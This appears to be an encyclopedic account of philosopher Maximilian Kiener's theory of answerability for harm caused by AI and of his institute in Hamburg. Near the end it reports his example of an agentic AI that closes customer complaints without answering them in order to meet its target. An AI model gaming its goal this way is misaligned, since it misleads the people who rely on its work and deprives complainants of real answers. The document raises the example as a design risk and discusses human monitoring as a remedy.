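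David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of responsibility, denies that the driver is answerable. In his view, people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgement. Harm reflects a person's judgement if he still endorses his reason for acting afterwards, or if it makes sense for him to reconsider his decision and change how he decides in future. The driver had no reason for hitting the child and nothing to correct. If the purpose of asking people to answer is to assess their judgement, Shoemaker is right about this case. But Kiener thinks answering also repairs the relationship between the person who caused the harm and those who suffered it, and this can be worthwhile even when there was no bad judgement.

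Other philosophers also separate responsibility from fault. Kiener credits the legal philosopher Antony Duff with introducing the idea that answerability can be strict. *Strict Moral Liability* (2019) defends the stronger thesis that strict liability, familiar from the law of civil wrongs, also exists in morality.

### Carol, Dan and the self-driving car

If a self-driving lorry hits the child, there may be no driver to answer for it, but many other people helped cause the accident. In his article on responsibility abundance, Kiener works through several versions of a crash involving Carol, the lead engineer of a self-driving car, and Dan, who uses it. He stipulates that neither is to blame.

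In one version, an anomaly in Carol's data-processing system and Dan's settings each make the car accelerate, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. Philosophers call this *symmetric overdetermination*. The standard example is two assassins whose bullets hit the same victim at the same time, each wound fatal by itself. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible. He follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. The fact that Dan also caused the crash does not excuse Carol.

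Kiener then changes the case so that only Dan's settings cause the acceleration. Carol has designed a backup safety system, which would have malfunctioned and made the car speed up if Dan's settings had not done so first. Kiener concludes that only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did not cause anything. This verdict is doubtful. The backup was supposed to intervene when other systems failed, and it evidently did not stop the car, so the victims might well want Carol to explain why. Kiener sets aside responsibility for omissions in this article, but it matters a great deal for AI, where harm often results from a test nobody ran or a warning nobody gave.

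Kiener thinks most accidents with AI involve *joint causation*, in which each contribution is necessary but none is sufficient. Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors detect clear road, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which would not have happened with different software or different tyres. (Dan knew about the tyres and trusted the car to cope, so some readers may think he was careless after all.)

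Sara Bernstein has argued that people are responsible only for the part of an outcome they cause. Kiener objects that a death has no parts to divide among people. If two assassins shoot someone and it takes both bullets to kill him, each is responsible for the whole death, since each partly caused it. Kiener accepts that *degrees* of responsibility may depend on causal contribution, but the way they depend on it varies with what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less when both bullets are needed, but if it means making a difference to whether it happens, each contributes more, because without his shot the victim would have lived.

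Kiener does not need to settle this, because a person is either answerable or not. A greater contribution can only strengthen her obligation to answer, or make it appropriate to approach her first.

Many others also meet the obligation clause. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it, as well as duties that come with their roles. For instance, testers must try unusual scenarios, interface designers must make warnings clear, regulators must keep safety rules up to date, and executives must not let profit override safety. When the car crashes, everyone who contributed is answerable. In an earlier talk abstract, Kiener (2023) also counts collectives among the responsible agents.

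### Too many people to ask

Responsibility abundance creates a dilemma. Victims cannot in practice hold hundreds of people answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener regards this as the real problem about responsibility for AI. He thinks it is easier to work on than the responsibility gap because it shows that a solution must give people a feasible and fair way to demand answers.

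The dilemma gives the 2022 proposal a new role. Critics had objected that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was answerable all along. By taking responsibility, she permits others to hold her answerable without pursuing everyone else, so she cannot complain of being unjustly singled out. Her declaration therefore works much as consent does, by making permissible what would otherwise wrong her. In the radiologist's case, the hospital could offer to answer to the family first, although the radiologist and the developers would remain answerable.

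This makes the power less mysterious, but it still depends on volunteers. It also does not help a victim who wants to hear from Dan when only Carol has come forward. Kiener's own remarks about degrees may contain a better solution. If it is appropriate to approach those who contributed most before the others, starting with them is not arbitrary, and the second half of the dilemma is less severe than he suggests.

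Critics could deny that strict answerability is genuine moral responsibility, or accept that it is but insist that a gap in blame remains. Kiener answers both objections by arguing that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap, because nobody expects anyone to be. He thinks that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to each other, it is unclear why they would also need blame. If the answers reveal that someone was at fault, others may still blame her.

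This reply relies on a practice that does not yet exist. Kiener himself accepts that nobody has worked out how to hold so many people answerable fairly, so for now the need for blame may remain. Some victims also want to see someone punished, as he acknowledged in 2022. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. He is responding to Peter Königs, who thinks such gaps exist but need not trouble anyone. Kiener can accept Champagne's definition, but he then has to show that faultless harm leaves no unmet need for blame, which is hard while victims disagree about what they need.

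Critics may also worry that the obligation clause covers too many people. Kiener restricts it to specific types of harm, so an engineer is not answerable for every remote effect of her work. But he says that even a minute contribution is enough, and the general obligation covers everyone involved in development or use. If a thousand people each owe the victim an explanation, each may feel that giving it is someone else's job. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar danger, that responsibility for autonomous agents becomes so diffuse that it is ineffective.

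The same paper also describes a case in which too few people might be answerable. People might come to trust an AI system to settle a certain kind of dispute, and the system might keep running long after its owner has gone. If it then causes harm because the world has changed, its developers may be dead or untraceable. Kiener could reply that those who still rely on the system or maintain it are answerable, provided they contributed to the harm. If there are no such people, his two clauses identify nobody living who could answer, and taking responsibility would not help because, on his view, an outsider cannot take it. Abundance therefore plausibly describes a car crash with a manufacturer and a user, but it may not hold for every AI system. In research on AI agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites his earlier paper alongside philosophical work on answerability.

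Part of the disagreement about gaps comes from different ideas of responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, published in the same 2025 journal issue as Kiener's article, Oimann and Tollon distinguish theorists who think we hold people responsible because they already are responsible from those who think the practice of holding people responsible determines who is. Those who believe in gaps belong to the first group, because they look for capacities such as control and find them missing.

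Kiener is hard to place in this scheme. His two clauses state facts that make a person answerable before anyone demands an answer, which puts him in the first group. But he supports them by describing what parents may expect of a driver, and he writes that people can take and negotiate some forms of responsibility rather than just discover them. This explains why the lorry driver example may not persuade a critic who thinks responsibility requires control.

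### The book and its use of law

In *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, a 176-page book that Hart published in October 2025, Kiener (2025) combines the paradox, strict answerability and the power of taking responsibility in one theory, then applies it to AI. He also examines the role of apologies in social life. The contents listed by the bookseller Akademika include chapters called "Pascal's Apology", "The Strictness First Approach" and "AI and the Value of Responsibility". The chapter on abundance comes directly before one called "Closing AI's Responsibility Gap at Will", so he still uses the language of the 2022 paper although he rejects the idea of a gap.

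The book uses legal responsibility as a guide to moral responsibility, a method Kiener now calls a "legal lead" instead of a "legal turn". He draws on two legal devices in particular.

One legal parallel is the reverse burden of proof in criminal law. Normally the prosecution must prove every element of its case, but for some offences the accused has to prove a particular defence. This resembles the position of the lorry driver, who must answer for the child's death and can then show that he was careful. The other parallel is the waiver of state immunity in international law. A state is generally immune from being sued in another country's courts, but it can give up this protection. Doing so allows the court to hear a claim against the state but does not create that claim. This is close to Kiener's later view of taking responsibility, on which the volunteer was already answerable and permits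 others to hold her to it.

However, legal rules often have purposes of their own. For example, a legislature may reverse the burden of proof because the accused has easier access to the evidence, but that doesn't imply that he owes anyone a moral explanation. The legal comparisons can show that a structure of responsibility is coherent and workable. Kiener still needs the argument about what the driver owes the child's parents to show that this structure also exists in morality.

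## The Hamburg institute, collaborators and public work since 2023

On 12 June 2023, Hamburg University of Technology announced Kiener's appointment as junior professor for Ethics in Technology. He told TU Hamburg that he wanted to use the potential of technologies such as AI while finding an ethically justified way to deal with their risks. He also hoped to give the university's graduates more interdisciplinary skills. He brought ethics and engineering together because "technology is never value-neutral", a claim he has often repeated since.

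It is unclear whether Kiener has been promoted from junior professor. In Germany this is a fixed-term post for early-career researchers, but its holders are also addressed as "Professor". He was still a junior professor when he gave his inaugural lecture in April 2024, according to TU Hamburg's *A look at the future of artificial intelligence*. By November 2026 the Institute for Ethics in Technology's *Team Overview* listed him as "Head of Institute, Professor at TUHH", which may reflect a promotion or just the courtesy form. The institute's *News* (2026) covers books, grants and student prizes from November 2023 to May 2026 but mentions no promotion.

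### The institute and its teaching

The institute has a core team of eleven: Kiener, one senior researcher, three postdoctoral researchers, three doctoral researchers and three research and teaching assistants. It also has twelve associates, mostly at other universities. Two of the postdoctoral researchers come from outside philosophy. Imke Hofmeister is an art historian who studies digital art, and Oliver Schmidt is a film scholar.

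Jonas Bozenhard, the third, wrote his Oxford doctorate on creativity and AI and works closely with Kiener on teaching and public events. Kevin Baum, the senior researcher, has degrees in philosophy and computer science and leads a group on responsible AI and machine ethics at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken. He studies whether human oversight of AI is effective and what explanations of AI systems are good for, so his work is more technical than Kiener's.

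Kiener supervises Leo Maedje's doctoral project on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Jan Hölzer, an external doctoral student at Mercedes-Benz, is looking for a systematic way to include ethics in the development of AI and self-driving cars. Valentin Weber's doctoral project is on the ethics of smart cities.

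Kiener and Bozenhard have taught a seminar called "Ethics in Technology", whose students enter a national competition, the Digital Future Challenge. In January 2024 three teams from the seminar were among the ten semi-finalists, chosen from 54 entries. One team came third in the final with an app that helps people cope with electricity shortages. The app combines financial incentives with nudges to save power, and the team devised its own standard for distributing energy fairly. Honda's European research institute had supplied the problem.

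Students also run some of the teaching. In 2024 three of them founded a Hamburg group of Blue Engineering, a German network in which engineering students design courses for each other on social and ecological responsibility. Their first seminar was about ethical decisions in choosing a career. The Claussen-Simon Foundation funds the group and Kiener's institute supervises it.

"Ethics by Design" is a free online course for the general public. The institute won funding for it from the Hamburg Open Online University in December 2023 and started work in April 2024, with Weber as coordinator. The course covers the ethical choices at each stage of an AI system's life, from the first idea to its use in society. In a recruitment system, for example, somebody has to decide what makes a good applicant long before the software can be tested for bias. Kiener and Weber made an accompanying podcast with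 NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns texts into spoken conversations, and edited the result. According to Hamburg Open Online University's *Critical Reflection*, the institute wanted both to examine AI and to use it as a medium.

### The smart-city project

The largest project the institute takes part in is Next Generation City Networking, which began on 24 January 2025. Nine research teams from TU Hamburg and HafenCity University work on it, with funding from the federal transport ministry. The teams are building a digital twin of a city district, a computer model that takes in live traffic data. They want to use it to find faster routes for emergency vehicles and to study the "15-minute city", where residents can reach everyday services within a quarter of an hour.

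Kiener's institute handles data protection, fairness, inclusion and safety. These concerns can conflict with the project's other aims, since location data that help an ambulance get through traffic can also reveal where people go. At a public transport summit in Hamburg in June 2025, the institute presented its work on how GPS data affect mobility, access and surveillance.

Weber has proposed a method called DECAVE for dealing with such conflicts during design. It combines three existing approaches. In value sensitive design, engineers identify the values at stake for everyone a technology affects. The capability approach is a way of judging a technology by what it enables people to do and be, and discourse ethics requires norms that those affected could accept in open discussion. Combining them doesn't guarantee an answer, because residents may still disagree about how much privacy to give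 up for a faster ambulance.

Much of the institute's other work involves companies. In September 2024 it joined the Responsible AI Alliance, whose members include Lufthansa, Otto and Airbus. The Deloitte Foundation has paid for scholarships of €500 a month for the institute's students and supported two academic events there. These ties give the researchers access to real design decisions, but could also make it awkward for them to tell a partner that it should not build something at all.

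### Work with Douglas, Hyman and Patterson

Kiener remains a research associate of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which hosted the launch of his book on responsibility and AI on 8 January 2026. His main collaborator there is Thomas Douglas, its director of research, who is also a senior associate of the Hamburg institute. According to TU Hamburg, Douglas and Kiener supervise doctoral students together, and Douglas advised Maedje during a visit to Oxford in May 2025.

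Douglas leads a project on the right to mental integrity and on "arational" influence, which roughly means influence that works other than by giving people reasons. This overlaps with Kiener's work on nudges. Their joint chapter "Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy" (2025), in the anthology *Ethics in Practice*, proposes a framework called TRICK for protecting patients' autonomy when brain implants use AI. Implants are a harder case than nudges because an implant could keep affecting a patient's moods or choices for years after she agreed to the operation, whereas a nudge influences a particular decision. The Institute for Ethics in Technology's *Events* lists Kiener among the speakers at the launch workshop for Douglas's book *Protecting Minds*, to be held in Hamburg on 13 January 2027.

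Kiener and John Hyman, who gave him his first research post, wrote "Responsibility and the Special Question 'Why?'", forthcoming in the journal *Philosophy*. The title refers to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason for acting. One can ask a man why he is sawing a plank. If he replies that he didn't realise it was his neighbour's, he rejects the question of why he was sawing *his neighbour's* plank, and he was not doing that intentionally.

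Hyman and Kiener raise four objections to this definition of intentional action. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they then argue that the question picks out a much broader category, all the conduct for which a person is responsible. This is plausible for carelessness. A woman who forgets to collect her child from school does not do so intentionally, but the child can ask her why she didn't come. The case of the lorry driver who faultlessly kills a child is harder. He could reject the question, as Anscombe allows, by saying he did not know the child was there, yet Kiener thinks he is responsible. The question must therefore differ from Anscombe's if it is to cover strict answerability.

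Hyman had given a talk with the same title, *Responsibility and the Special Question, 'Why?'*, while he was still a fellow of The Queen's College, Oxford. In the abstract, he argued that legal theorists' conception of responsibility could transform the philosophical study of it. Kiener's use of law as a guide to moral responsibility thus has a close precedent in Hyman's work.

Kiener has also worked on economic duress with Dennis Patterson of Rutgers University, where they discussed a joint paper at a workshop in spring 2025. They draw on Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century natural law theorist, and consider the roles that the parties to a contract have in relation to each other, much as Kiener's account of consent considers the doctor's role.

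### The handbook and a new argument about vagueness

In November 2023 Routledge published *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Responsibility*, which Kiener edited. More than forty scholars contributed to its sections on the history, theory and practice of responsibility, from Aristotle to the governance of AI. Kiener wrote the introduction and the chapter "Varieties of Answerability".

In July 2025, Kiener spoke at the Joint Session, a large annual philosophy conference in Britain. He argued that responsibility is a vague concept, although philosophers usually treat it as precise. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, some people are neither clearly responsible nor clearly not responsible for an outcome. Such a person can settle the matter by taking responsibility, which Kiener regards as a normative power.

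Taking responsibility here has a new function, which is to settle borderline cases. This proposal is more modest than the 2022 one, because the volunteer does not create responsibility out of nothing. But it helps only if borderline cases are common, and a critic who thinks responsibility requires control may regard many AI accidents as cases where clearly nobody is responsible.

### Public statements on AI

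Kiener began writing about AI for general readers on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog. "The ABC of Responsible AI" opens with an incident in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Her mother intervened. Kiener asks whether Amazon, her parents or the authorities that let Alexa onto the market would have been responsible if the girl had been hurt.

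In June 2022 Kiener reviewed a lecture series by the American philosopher Peter Railton, who had suggested that a social contract could regulate relations between people and AI systems. Kiener (2022), in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, called the idea ingenious but doubted that AI could be a party to a contract in the usual sense. He argued that parties to a social contract have interests, and that satisfying an interest makes someone better off, whereas AI systems have no well-being. He also distinguished trust from reliance. A friend who doesn't turn up on moving day betrays one's trust, but a computer that breaks down only frustrates one's reliance on it. Railton replied that a system has real interests of its own kind, because events can advance the objectives in its reward function.

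In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, a post that followed in September, Kiener (2022) explains why nobody may be responsible for harm caused by AI and why this would matter. Besides control and foresight, he considers the view that people are responsible for what reflects their character, judgement or regard for others. An accident with a self-driving car may reflect none of these in anyone. He thinks that losing blame might do little damage in some areas of life, but that losing answerability could be more serious because people would lose a conversation in which they treat one another as equals. He left both questions open, but his later work develops the second.

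Kiener gave his inaugural lecture in Hamburg, "Ethics in Technology and the Future of Morality", on 17 April 2024. It dealt with AI systems that choose job applicants or decide what treatment patients need, and that may pick up human prejudices from their data. He argued that developers should build in ethical standards from the start, just as children learn right from wrong early on. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback that rewards some of its outputs. The comparison with children is limited because people also decide what to reward, and may reward the prejudices they want to remove. Kiener also proposed that everyone who develops or uses powerful AI should continually commit to answering for it, so that society can discuss which technologies it wants.

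Kiener's most detailed remarks on recent AI are in *Ethics is not a hindrance, but a driver of innovation* (2025), an interview for the magazine of the management consultancy Staufen. He thought the European Union's AI Act could create trust and make investment safer, though he acknowledged the bureaucratic burden on small companies. He compared agentic AI, meaning systems that make and carry out decisions themselves, to a "highly motivated intern with little judgment". He said the main difficulty is setting such a system clear goals without provoking "dangerous shortcuts". For instance, a system told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them without answering them.

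As a remedy, Kiener proposed clear responsibilities and continuous human monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with his September 2022 post, where he wrote that AI can work too fast and in too complex a way for people to intervene. Monitoring would then have to rely on other software or on limits that people set beforehand. He discussed neither in the interview.

On 18 May 2026 Kiener spoke about AI avatars at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin. These avatars talk to people and present a face and a personality. In *Working for Us or on Us?*, Kiener (2026) warns that the line between informing and influencing becomes thin when an interface is conversational. An avatar may support a person's own decisions, or it may shape her beliefs without her noticing. He argued that ethical design gives a company a competitive advantage because people trust ethically designed avatars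 more and value them more over time. This is true only if users can tell which avatars are ethically designed. An avatar that steers its users unnoticed may be more profitable, and in that case regulation has to ensure ethical design because competition does not.

The next day he hosted 25 HamburgAmbassadors, volunteers who represent the city abroad, for a meeting on AI. He talked with an AI avatar on stage to illustrate that every technical decision is also an ethical one. "Ethics cannot be outsourced," he said, according to TU Hamburg's *AI for Hamburg* (2026). He has given similar advice to policymakers, and his re:publica speaker profile mentions work with the German parliament, the European Commission and the House of Lords.

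### Superintelligence and catastrophic risk

Kiener has said very little in public about superintelligence or the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. In the review of Railton's lectures, he mentions a superintelligence that might threaten human existence, but only to explain that Railton was concerned with the AI systems that existed at the time. Kiener's own comments are also about those systems.

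Kiener goes slightly further in the post of September 2022, writing that AI may become "the last human invention" at some point after 2030 if it improves itself and takes over research, and that some people call this an intelligence explosion. He adds that some such statements will remain controversial, then turns to self-driving cars and discriminatory algorithms. He does not estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is or discuss whether people could keep control of AI afterwards.

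Since then, he has come closest to the problem of alignment, making AI pursue the goals people intend, in his remark about dangerous shortcuts. He also discussed AI safety on the television channel SAT.1 in September 2025, in a programme about work, chatbots and AI in northern Germany. His theory of responsibility is designed for accidents after which the victims or their families can demand an answer, and it would need additions to cover a disaster that left few people to ask or answer. Others at the institute work more directly on these subjects. Baum's research includes technical AI safety and alignment, and Gary O'Brien, an associate based in Hong Kong, studies the ethics of catastrophic and existential risks.
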